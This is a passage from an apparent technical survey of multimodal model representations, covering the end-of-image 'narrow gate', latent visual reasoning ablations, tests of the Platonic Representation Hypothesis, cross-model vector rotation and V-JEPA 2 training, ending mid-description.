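Both studies used models built around existing language models. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, first posted in December 2024) compared four such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on both images and text from the start.

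The median cosine similarity between image and text vectors rose with depth from about 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision, stayed below 0.1 throughout Chameleon, and fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3. When the researchers grouped the vectors by position in the space, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained either only image tokens or only text tokens. The image codes in these two models are discrete, as words are, but their representations are less similar to those of words than LLaVA-OneVision's continuous patches are, so discrete input evidently doesn't make a representation word-like.

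Serra and colleagues found that much of the information passing from the image to the text goes through a single token that marks the end of the image. They blocked text tokens from attending either to this token or to the image tokens before it, and measured performance on visual question answering and captioning.

| Model and task | Unchanged | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
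|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

LLaVA depends entirely on its many image tokens, while Chameleon depends mainly on the single token after them. Emu3 is less clear, because blocking the image tokens did more harm to its question answering. Serra and colleagues describe both Chameleon and Emu3 as having a "narrow gate", but in Emu3 a good deal of information evidently bypasses that single token.

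The researchers also replaced the end-of-image vector with one from a picture of a different animal and had the model complete the sentence "This animal is a". At the most effective layers, the new animal became more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, so in these models this one vector carries enough information to determine which animal the model names. The replacement had no effect in LLaVA.

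Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues predicted that such models would have a visual workspace component. The separation only weakly supports this prediction, because Serra and colleagues did not look for a workspace.

Further training can make such a model much less dependent on the gate. When Serra and colleagues hid the end-of-image token from the text during further training, the model learned to use the other image tokens, and its performance without the gate came close to normal. The ability to generate images does not by itself explain the gate, since Janus and VILA-U, two of the models built on existing language models, also generate images but spread the information over many tokens. Chameleon and Emu3 differ from them in being trained from scratch and in using image codes that describe local appearance, so the comparison can't show which difference keeps pictures and words apart.

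## Models trained to reason in image-like vectors

A vision-language model's image patches can hold detail that no word expresses, but when the model reasons step by step, each step normally ends in a token from its vocabulary. Several research groups have tried to remove this restriction through latent visual reasoning, which trains models to produce continuous vectors between the question and the answer. The resulting systems score higher than the models they started from, but their answers hardly change when researchers replace the vectors with meaningless ones. If the method worked as intended, it would be a clear case of reasoning in a non-linguistic format, because the vectors need not match any word and their training targets come largely from pictures.

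### How Monet produces its vectors

Monet is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. It outputs a special marker to start reasoning visually, then stops choosing tokens and uses the vector from its last layer as the input for the next position. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker returns it to ordinary text. The answer can draw on the new vectors as well as the picture and the question.

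Monet was trained on worked solutions that include intermediate images, usually a crop of the relevant region. For a question about the colour of a motorcycle in a street scene, the intermediate image might be a close-up of the motorcycle. A "teacher" model was first fine-tuned on these solutions with the images included. A student model was then trained to generate vectors similar to the teacher's activations without receiving the crop.

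Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, give a general formula for the training of Monet and three similar systems:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | earlier text, z, x) + γ (1/K) Σ d(ẑₖ, zₖ*)

Here x is the picture and question, y the text of T tokens, and z the K vectors available to the text. The first term rewards correct text. The second penalises the distance d between each generated vector ẑₖ and its target zₖ*, weighted by γ. A later stage of reinforcement learning usually drops the targets and rewards correct answers.

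The other three systems differ mainly in their targets. LVR's targets are the image encoder's vectors for the relevant region of the full picture, while LanteRn crops that region and encodes it separately. ILVR generates several blocks of vectors, and its targets come from a slowly updated copy of the model.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Monet averaged 67.6% accuracy on four benchmarks that test fine visual detail, compared with 63.5% for the original Qwen model. Qwen reached 66.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without image-like vectors, so the vectors could account for only 0.7 points of Monet's 4.1-point gain.

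### Replacing the vectors

Viveiros and colleagues let each of the four systems begin its visual reasoning, then replaced its vectors with zeros, random noise, or vectors made from part of an unrelated picture. In a fourth test, they inserted the closing marker immediately, so the model produced no vectors. They used two benchmarks: BLINK, which tests spatial reasoning and locating objects, and V*, which tests finding small details. For every system on each benchmark, at least one replacement kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal.

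They also supplied the correct vectors, made from the intermediate images, on questions from VisCoT. VisCoT is the main source of training data for three of the systems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the results for Monet and LanteRn were measured after reinforcement learning.

| Vectors | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Correct ones | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |
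| From an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |

LVR did as well with no vectors as with the correct ones. Some replacements did lower scores. Before reinforcement learning, Monet's score fell from 76% to 41% when zeros replaced its vectors. But it scored 78% with no vectors, so the zeros probably disrupted the model rather than depriving it of useful information.

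### When the vectors matter

The training data may explain why the models ignore their vectors. Each crop repeats part of a picture the model already has, and the target vectors are compressed versions of the crops. To test this explanation, Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn with uninformative placeholders instead of vectors. It scored 79%, the same as a version trained on the crops and given the correct vectors during the test.

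They then hid the relevant region of each picture, so that only the vectors contained the information needed. A model trained this way scored 75% with the correct vectors and 59–61% with uninformative ones. A model can therefore learn to use such vectors when it has no other source for the information they contain.

A more natural test used shapes like the pieces in Tetris. The model was given a shape A, a rotated copy B and a different shape C, and had to choose which of four pictures showed C after the same rotation. The intermediate image showed the rotation. After 4,000 training examples, the model answered 86% of 400 new questions correctly when it received the correct vectors. When the vectors were replaced with zeros, its accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance.

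However, the model scored only 33% when it used the vectors it generated itself. A version trained with placeholders scored 34%, so learning to generate the vectors gave no advantage over leaving them out. The model could use a picture of the rotation, but its own vectors were not an adequate substitute.

The generated vectors were also very similar to each other. In LanteRn, before reinforcement learning, those for different VisCoT pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the correct vectors. This suggests that the generated vectors may carry little information, although small differences between similar vectors can still be informative. The correct vectors for the Tetris task, for example, had a similarity of 0.90 and still supported 86% accuracy. Better evidence comes from matching each generated vector to its own target among 300 candidates. The right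 target was among the ten closest at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. A probe trained to predict the rotation from the generated vectors would be a more direct test.

### Asking the vectors new questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, also found that the vectors in Monet, LVR and an earlier system called Mirage barely varied from one question to another. When they gave Monet the same vector at every step of every question, its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

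Mirage had learned to plan routes around obstacles, a task that seems to need more than a close-up of the picture. Yet replacing its vectors with noise also made little difference to its performance. Performance dropped sharply only when the researchers set the vectors close to zero in one version of the model, and that version began to repeat itself.

They also tested whether Monet's vectors contain visual information that could help answer other questions. They collected the vectors Monet had produced for questions from V*, then wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about other attributes of the same objects. Given only the vectors and the new question, the model did worse than a model that guessed from the text alone. Given the original picture, Monet answered 23 of the 30 correctly (76.67%).

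This test counts against the idea that the vectors work like a mental picture that the model can inspect again. The vectors might still hold some information, such as the motorcycle's colour, which the first question asked about, but not its position. The model had also never learned to answer from these vectors without a picture, so the unfamiliar input may have lowered its accuracy. Thirty questions are too few for a precise estimate.

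Li, Chen and colleagues then rewrote Monet's training examples so that words described what each intermediate image showed. Monet had learned vectors from the same images, but a model trained on the descriptions beat it by 4.0% on HRBench-8K, a test with high-resolution pictures, and by 4.9% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test with varied real-world scenes.

### Keeping only the markers

Guo and colleagues separated the vectors from the markers around them. They studied Monet, ILVR and their own system, MVH, each at two stages of training. They designed MVH to give the vectors a better chance of holding visual information. Its 20 training targets are an average over the whole picture, averages over nine regions, and ten vectors for places relevant to the question. MVH's vectors varied more between pictures, with a similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96–0.97 for ILVR and Monet, and its average accuracy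 of 69.7% was the highest of the three.

In the main tests, however, MVH generated only eight of its 20 vectors. The ten question-specific targets come last in the sequence, so the tests seem to have omitted the positions trained to hold the most relevant details. Generating all 20 changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, which suggests those details did not help much either.

To measure what the markers contribute, the researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly with its vectors but incorrectly with both vectors and markers blocked. They then restored only the two markers. The table gives the share of these questions that the model answered correctly again.

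| System | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, first stage | 100% of 18 | 98% of 125 | 98% of 125 | 78% of 308 |
| MVH, second stage | 100% of 7 | 97% of 34 | 98% of 62 | 91% of 58 |
| ILVR, first stage | 100% of 48 | 100% of 162 | 100% of 168 | 100% of 346 |
| ILVR, second stage | 100% of 35 | 92% of 120 | 91% of 133 | 83% of 390 |
| Monet, first stage | 90% of 30 | 88% of 43 | 87% of 61 | 45% of 77 |
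| Monet, second stage | 50% of 2 | 61% of 28 | 62% of 29 | 0% of 2 |

For MVH and ILVR, the markers alone recovered 78–100% of the questions gained. These percentages don't measure overall accuracy. The gains are relative to a model that was prevented from working as it had learned to, which may do badly simply because its training examples always included the markers.

Some systems depend heavily on the markers. When Guo and colleagues set the markers' embeddings to zero but kept the vectors, average accuracy fell by 58.5 points in first-stage MVH and by 65.1 in first-stage ILVR. On V*, both models kept opening new blocks of vectors without finishing. The same change lowered accuracy by no more than two points in Monet and second-stage ILVR.

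Replacing the vectors' contents lowered average accuracy by at most 2.7 points, which is small compared with total accuracy but not compared with the few points that these methods gain. The largest drops were in Monet, at 2.7 points before reinforcement learning and 2.4 after, and its accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. Monet's vectors may therefore contribute slightly, although unnatural replacements could also lower accuracy slightly by themselves.

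To avoid unnatural replacements, the researchers replaced each question's vectors with real ones from another question. The models then gave the other question's answer 5.3–12.7% of the time, which is what one would expect if the swapped vectors had no effect. A model that ignored the swap and was right 70% of the time would pick each of the three wrong options about 10% of the time, on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

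In another test, the researchers blanked the picture and supplied the vectors that first-stage MVH had generated when the picture was present. Accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% when the model had the picture. The test used just 58 examples, and within its margin of error, the vectors could have restored none of the lost accuracy or more than a quarter of it.

### Vectors that respond to the picture

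The best evidence for the method comes from a system that does without intermediate images as targets. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, train a model to infer useful vectors Z from the picture and question x together with the correct answer y. Because the answer is unavailable in use, the model also learns to predict vectors from x alone. The danger is that the first set of vectors simply encodes the answer, which the second cannot do. The training objective therefore pulls the two distributions, q and p, towards each other:

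loss = text loss + β KL(q(Z|x,y) ‖ p(Z|x)) + γ KL(p(Z|x) ‖ q(Z|x,y))

KL measures the mismatch between two distributions. The β term adjusts only p, so that it learns from q, which is given the answer. The γ term adjusts only q and penalizes it for relying on vectors that p could not predict.

On V*, this model scored 84.29%, compared with 83.25% for Monet and 76.44% for the original Qwen model. The lead over Monet is only two of V*'s 191 questions. The gain on BLINK was larger, from an average of 56.08% to 66.91%. Jigsaw puzzles contributed most, with scores rising from 45.33% to 77.33%. But PixelReasoner, which edits the picture with tools and reasons in text, reached 72.00% on the same puzzles, so a high score doesn't require reasoning in vectors.

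Li, Gao and colleagues also covered parts of each picture and measured how much the vectors changed. When the question was about a motorcycle's colour, covering the motorcycle changed the vectors most. Replacing the picture also changed the vectors more than replacing the text did. These results are good evidence that the vectors depend on relevant parts of the picture, unlike the nearly constant vectors in the earlier systems.

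These analyses measure changes in the vectors, not in the answers. MVH's vectors also changed with the picture, yet replacing them made little difference. The paper's ablations don't include an equally strong intervention, such as replacing the vectors with zeros or another picture's vectors and scoring the answers. The closest ablation adds random noise scaled to the model's uncertainty, which lowered accuracy on V* from 84.29% to 82.20%. The researchers interpret the small drop as robustness, but it would also be small if the model made little use of the vectors.

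In *Mull-Tokens*, Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025) give the model a fixed set of placeholder tokens to process together, instead of feeding vectors back one at a time. They first train the placeholders to represent steps in either text or images, then reward only the answer. They report an average gain of 3% over their strongest baseline and up to 16% on puzzles. They acknowledge that a model could still bypass the placeholders, and use reinforcement learning to discourage this. Training on intermediate images could improve the rest of the network even if the placeholders don't represent an image during the test, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model reasons in the placeholders.

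### Perceiving and reasoning without words

Removing the generated vectors from these systems usually changed little, but LLaVA-OneVision cannot answer questions about pictures without its image patches. Training makes the model depend on the patches because they are its only source of information about the picture, whereas the generated vectors mostly repeat what the patches supply. A model that perceives pictures non-verbally therefore doesn't automatically reason non-verbally, even when developers provide a place for it to do so.

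The Tetris experiment shows that designers must both make the vectors necessary and train the model to generate them accurately. When a model reasons in words, each input comes from a fixed set of token vectors, so choosing a token removes small inaccuracies in the last vector, though a wrong word remains wrong. A vector fed straight back carries its inaccuracies into the next step. Viveiros and colleagues found signs that such errors accumulate, and Ray and colleagues cite the same problem as a reason not to feed vectors back.

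The difficulty also arises in text-only models that reason in vectors. Viveiros and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could shorten or remove such a model's vectors without affecting its performance on logic problems, although the vectors mattered more in mathematics.

These tests don't rule out non-verbal reasoning elsewhere in a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku developed its curve for counting characters without any special positions or targets for it, and a vision-language model might similarly compare shapes in its ordinary layers while it reads the question. The causal tests also cover only a few model designs, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and these models can all access the whole picture while they answer. Guo and colleagues note that a model with restricted access to the picture might rely more on what its vectors contain.

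## Separately trained vision and language models compared

Most of the image systems described so far contain a language model, and most learned from captions. A sharper comparison is between a vision model trained without text and a language model trained without images, to see whether their representations arrange the same things in the same way. If they do, the distinction between linguistic and non-linguistic representations matters much less, because training on either source would lead to the same result. The representations match on broad categories but much less on the differences between similar things, and the most striking evidence of a deeper match covers only things that have names.

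### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) treat pictures and texts as projections of one underlying reality. They conjecture that as models grow and learn from more varied data, those trained on pictures and those trained on texts will come to represent that reality in the same way. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. As evidence, Huh and colleagues reported that larger vision and language models agree more on which items are close together.

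Sutskever had called text "a projection of the world" a year earlier. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), people who favour learning from language alone have taken the hypothesis as support, reasoning that if every kind of data leads to the same representation, text is the most convenient kind to use.

By a model of reality, Huh and colleagues mean a model of the probabilities of events in the world. Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised network that learns which things occur together. In such a network, the similarity of two things a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information:

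PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose cups appear in 10% of scenes, saucers in 4%, and both together in 2%. If cups and saucers appeared independently, they would be together in 0.4% of scenes. The actual rate is five times that, so the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of this ratio, is about 1.6. A model could learn this number from photographs of kitchens or from stories set in them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear whether a network that reproduces such numbers knows reality literally or only metaphorically. Photographs and stories also record the same events at different rates. Huh and colleagues expected this to limit agreement between the models but left open how much it matters.

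### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because the vectors differ in length and their individual numbers have no common meaning. They can compare which items each model places close together. They take n photographs with captions, give the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and list each item's k nearest neighbours in each. If V(i) and T(i) are the two lists for item i, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour agreement is

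agreement = (1/n) Σ |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that the lists are always the same, and 0 that they never overlap. Here is an invented example with four items and k = 1:

| Item | Nearest for the vision model | Nearest for the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Fire engine | Fire engine | 1 |
| Fire engine | Bus | Bus | 1 |
| Fern | Rose | Rose | 1 |
| Rose | Fire engine (also red) | Fern (also a plant) | 0 |

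The agreement is 3/4, or 0.75. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.33 here.

With four items, the models only have to agree that a bus is more like a fire engine than like a plant for the bus to score 1. If a thousand more buses are added, the vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle as the closest match, while the language model picks one whose caption names the same make. The score for the bus then falls to 0, although neither model has changed.

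### From a thousand items to 15 million

Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) of each of 1,024 items from Wikipedia. Koepke and colleagues started from the same items but searched for neighbours in a much larger pool of up to 15 million pictures and captions from the web. Agreement between DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and OpenLlama-3B, a small text-only model, fell from 0.135, an average of 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten, to 0.008. Most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues examined in the large pool were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. For the single nearest neighbour, agreement fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

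The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a pool of that size. But two identical representations would agree fully in a pool of any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models came much closer to this, still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools, so crowding alone does not explain the steep drop between vision and language models.

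When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the pool size so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLlama stayed about the same. The nearest 1% is ten items in a pool of 1,024 and 150,000 in a pool of 15 million. The models therefore agree on large neighbourhoods, roughly the size of a category, but disagree about which items are closest within them. In a pool of 1 million, the tendency of stronger language models to match vision better also disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k covered 1%.

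Part of the low agreement comes from the measure, which relies on a one-to-one match between pictures and captions, even though many captions fit a given photograph. Adding extra captions per picture or extra pictures per caption lowered scores for that reason alone.

To examine the shared structure without relying on nearest neighbours, the researchers used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with captions of up to 500 words written by Gemini. They first measured agreement with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which mostly reflects the main directions in which representations vary. By this measure, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as well as two vision models did. The figure was only 51–58% with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how models rank the distances between all pairs of items. When the researchers reduced every representation to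 its three main directions, the RSA score was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. Models of the same kind agree about the restored directions, which shows that these are not noise.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. Their ImageNet results do not fully fit this conclusion. Agreement between vision and language models on the order of photographs within one class, a fine distinction, reached 77–85% of the level between two vision models, compared with 51–58% for all photographs together. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100–250 words, so short captions do not fully explain the gap.

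### Scores that rise with the size of a model

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different weakness in the evidence. Larger models can appear more alike even if they have nothing in common, partly because their vectors are longer. The study used 1,024 items and vectors of up to eight times that many numbers. With so many numbers for so few items, CKA gives even unrelated data some similarity. Depth can also make models appear more alike, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

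Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each photograph has the wrong one, repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

calibrated = max[(observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

If the observed score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is about 0.17.

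Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances. This is weaker than the original claim, since two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

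A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the result may depend on the choice of layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the calibrated CKA trend keeps the same direction in the middle and last layers, but leaves open whether the overall arrangement converges.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why models can have the same things as neighbours but at different distances. It proposes that each thing has a few attributes, such as "bridge" or "tourist attraction", and that every good model represents the thing as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. If so, things that share many attributes will be neighbours in all such models, but the distances between them will differ because each model weights the attributes differently. As evidence, the paper reports that sparse features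 extracted from the models' vectors often matched better between vision and language than the original vectors did.

If this is right, the shared part consists of discrete, reusable attributes, which is one feature of a language-like format. But a sparse autoencoder itself imposes the separation into discrete attributes, so the better match is only weak evidence about format.

### Clean captions and the dispute over the trend

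Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend in the original study continued. They compared 55 language models with DINOv2 on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and extended the line fitted to the older models. For tests of knowledge and reasoning, this line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued for two older measures of language prediction and common sense.

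Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the captions were the cause. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several collections of pictures. The table shows the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its agreement with DINOv3.

| Captions | Correlation |
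|---|---|
| Short, generated by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation held when the captions were shortened, so the quality of a caption seems to matter more than its length. The trend was strong for science questions but not significant for mathematical word problems, which have less to do with what pictures show.

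The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Koepke and colleagues asked whether new models continue the earlier trend, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether more capable models match vision better across a mixed group of old and new models. Agreement could rise across the whole group and still level off among the newest models. Herbst and colleagues also used only 1,024 items and ten neighbours in their main tests, so their results concern broad categories and don't contradict the collapse in agreement among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues also fairly criticise the Aristotelian hypothesis on this point, because its "local neighbourhood" is the nearest 1% of a small collection.

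For comparison, Herbst and colleagues also report scores for pairs of models of the same kind. These pairs scored about 0.5, so even two vision models share only about half of an item's neighbours. With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. CLIP scored lower than the separately trained pairs, although it learned to match pictures with captions. Evidently, placing each picture near its own caption does not ensure that pictures and captions have the same neighbours.

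### Video encoders

Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of clips. The results resembled those for photographs, even though video shows movement that captions often leave out. After calibration, CKA showed no trend with model size, while agreement on neighbours rose with the language model's ability, but only with the two larger video encoders. These encoders had received further training on labelled human actions, but versions without it showed the same trend.

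Koepke and colleagues tested a later version of VideoMAE on up to 100,000 clips. Agreement again fell as the collection grew, but held steady when k was kept at 1% of the number of clips. Stronger language models matched the video encoder only slightly better. Neither study isolates movement, so the agreement may reflect the objects and places in the clips rather than what happened in them.

### Carrying a word from one model to another

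These comparisons all measure resemblance, which may have no effect on what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested for an effect by moving directions from one model into another. The directions were J-lens vectors, each of which is the direction that on average most increases a model's tendency to produce a particular word.

They computed these vectors in both models for a set of shared words, subtracted the average, and searched for the rotation R that best turned one set into the other:

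R a(w) ≈ b(w)

The vector for word w is a(w) in the source model and b(w) in the receiving model. A rotation R can turn or mirror the whole set of vectors but not stretch it. They then applied R to the source vector of a word not used in the fitting, added the result to the receiving model's activations, and observed the output.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, "dog" and "bus" point to 0° and 120° in one model, and to 90° and 205° in the other. The best single rotation is 87.5°. If "cat" points to 20° in the first model, the rotation predicts 107.5° in the second. If its true direction there is 115°, the prediction is off by 7.5°, which may be close enough for the model to output "cat". The method can work only to the extent that the angles between words are similar in both models.

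Rotation worked well between language models of different families. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others across 56 model pairings. In late layers, the rotated vector made its word the top prediction at least 96.9% of the time, on average, in every size group. The rotated vectors also had similar effects on other words. For example, a vector that makes "dog" more likely should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor". The rotated vectors reproduced such patterns 92% as well as the best linear map, which can stretch vectors as well as rotate them.

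They then tried three kinds of model that handle pictures. The first two rows of this table show the share of tests in which the new object appeared in the answer or picture. The last two show the rise in the target's score relative to other classes or words, in natural-log units, where a rise of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

| From and to | Rotated vector | Receiver's own vector | Control |
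|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL-2B, half of the image | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model to SDXL | 55% | 89% | at most 0.2% |
| Language model to ImageNet classifier | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet classifier to language model | 3.11 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

The controls mostly used rotations fitted on mismatched words. They show that the effect depends on pairing the words correctly and that adding just any large vector doesn't produce it.

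### What changed in the vision-language model

Murphy and Brostow showed Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, two photographs of a dog side by side. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it, and added it to the patches of the left half. When they asked what was on each side, Qwen3-VL named an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, it named the new object only in the altered half 92% of the time, about as often as when that half contained a real photograph of the object (90%). When they altered whole images, it named the new object 87% of the time.

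The change also affected answers to questions that did not name the object, such as whether it had wheels or could fly. When the old and new objects had different right answers, the altered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time. Writing the new word in the prompt produced that answer only 17–21% of the time.

This is good evidence that a direction learned from text can act on particular places in an image. It is weaker evidence that text and vision lead to the same representation, because the researchers also used words to define Qwen3-VL's own directions, by tracing how the patches affect the word that the model's language part answers with. The plain patch activations, averaged over captioned photographs, had no detectable similarity in arrangement to the language models' activations. Clutter in the photographs probably accounts for part of this. With cleanly cropped objects,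 a rotation fitted on activations succeeded in 47% of tests and one fitted on J-lens vectors in 58%.

Much simpler word vectors also worked. GloVe assigns each word 300 numbers based on how often words occur near each other. Rotated GloVe vectors changed the object in 51% of whole-image tests, compared with 74% for J-lens vectors limited to 300 dimensions. A good part of the effect therefore requires only the kind of regularity found in these word counts. Some of the effect also doesn't depend on what is in the picture, since vectors like the one that turned dogs into elephants still produced the new object's name for 26% of plain grey images.

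SDXL generates pictures from written prompts. Given the prompt for a photo of a wardrobe, it drew a fish after the researchers added the direction from "wardrobe" to "fish" to the output of its two text encoders. They did this before picture generation began, so the transfer was from one text model to another. The success rate was 55%, but it fell to 26% on a larger set of 229 classes.

### ImageNet classifiers and their labels

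The classifiers are a better test because they were trained without text. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes, and 23 language models. For each pairing of a vision model with a language model, they fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others, after removing close relatives of the test classes from the fitting set. All 437 pairings showed a positive effect in both directions.

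The effect was modest, at 20–23% of what a model's own vectors achieved. With the best linear map, applied at a later layer, the target class rose from an average rank of 495 to 94 and entered the top five for just over 20% of images. Its siblings, the other classes under the same heading, rose about two-thirds as much. The target beat all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The transfer from text to vision therefore preserves mainly the broad category, which is consistent with what Koepke and colleagues found among neighbours.

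Language also influences these classifiers indirectly. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. A classifier receives class numbers rather than names during training, but the classes group photographs as English nouns do, so some of what the network learns comes from language.

Murphy and Brostow attached a simple ImageNet classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision encoders trained without labels. They left the encoders unchanged and compared the resulting J-lens vectors with those of language models. Agreement on neighbours was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they obtained after replacing the encoders' layers with random ones, and it declined in larger encoders. The encoders' ordinary activations agreed better with the language models, at 0.215. So a vision model can arrange things somewhat as a language model does without having the matching output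 directions, which seem to require end-to-end training towards named categories.

Murphy and Brostow asked four language models either to imagine seeing an object or simply to describe it. The instruction to imagine made no clear difference to how well the models agreed with the ImageNet classifiers. This side result bears on the earlier report that a sensory word in the prompt moves text-only models closer to vision.

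### Actions, and things without names

The same method works between video models. Murphy and Brostow rotated vectors for actions, such as playing the guitar, from one video classifier to another. The receiving model's top answer became the intended action for 48–68% of clips, depending on the group of models, and for at most 0.2% when the actions were mismatched. Eight of these classifiers also arranged 40 actions similarly to five text-only language models, and the similarity was stronger in the classifiers' J-lens vectors than in their patch activations. Murphy and Brostow did not try to steer a video model with a vector from text.

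One of the video models was V-JEPA 2, whose encoder learned without labels to predict hidden parts of videos. Rotations mapped action vectors between V-JEPA 2 and the other models about as well as the best linear map did. Scrambling the encoder made V-JEPA 2 much less similar to the other models, so the encoder contributes to the match. But the vectors came from a classifier that Meta had trained on 174 described actions, such as pushing something from left to right. The other models in the comparison were also video models trained on these actions, so the result doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 arranges them as a language model would.

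Even a perfect rotation of this kind would not show that the models agree about everything they represent. Fitting and testing the rotation both require a word or class on each side, so they leave out an object's exact outline or the camera angle. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) give a condition under which two whole representations would match. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn to predict the representation of one input from that of a related one. If the related inputs in text and in vision connect the same states of the world, the two learned representations are the same up to a rotation. Ordinary captions are unlikely to meet this condition fully, since one caption fits photographs taken from many angles.

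Koepke and colleagues came closest to a test without names when they compared models within single ImageNet classes, where every picture has the same label. Agreement was fairly high, which suggests that the models share some differences that no single word covers, when the captions describe them at length. The comparison cannot test for differences that the captions leave out.

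## V-JEPA 2: motion and physics in a video model trained without text

The comparisons between separately trained models relied on captions or named classes, and they included V-JEPA 2 only through a classifier for described actions. Its encoder, which Meta published in 2025, was trained on video without any text. The encoder represents an object's direction of motion in a circular code spread over dozens of dimensions, unlike a sentence or the short list of variables in a physics simulator. A language model connected to such an encoder can answer questions about videos, but it may fail to use motion information that a simple probe can easily read from the encoder.

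### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

V-JEPA 2 is a JEPA for video, so it learns by predicting representations instead of pixels or words. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which repeats these steps for every clip:

1. A program cuts the clip into tokens, each covering a square of 16 × 16 pixels over two frames. A clip of 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels gives 2,048 tokens.
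2. The program hides most of the tokens, in large blocks.
3. The encoder E turns the remaining tokens, x, into vectors.
4. The predictor P takes these vectors and the positions Δ of the hidden tokens, and predicts a vector for each hidden token.
5. A second encoder, Ē, processes the complete clip y and supplies the target vectors that P should have predicted.

The training then adjusts E and P to reduce the absolute differences between prediction and target, counted only at the hidden positions:

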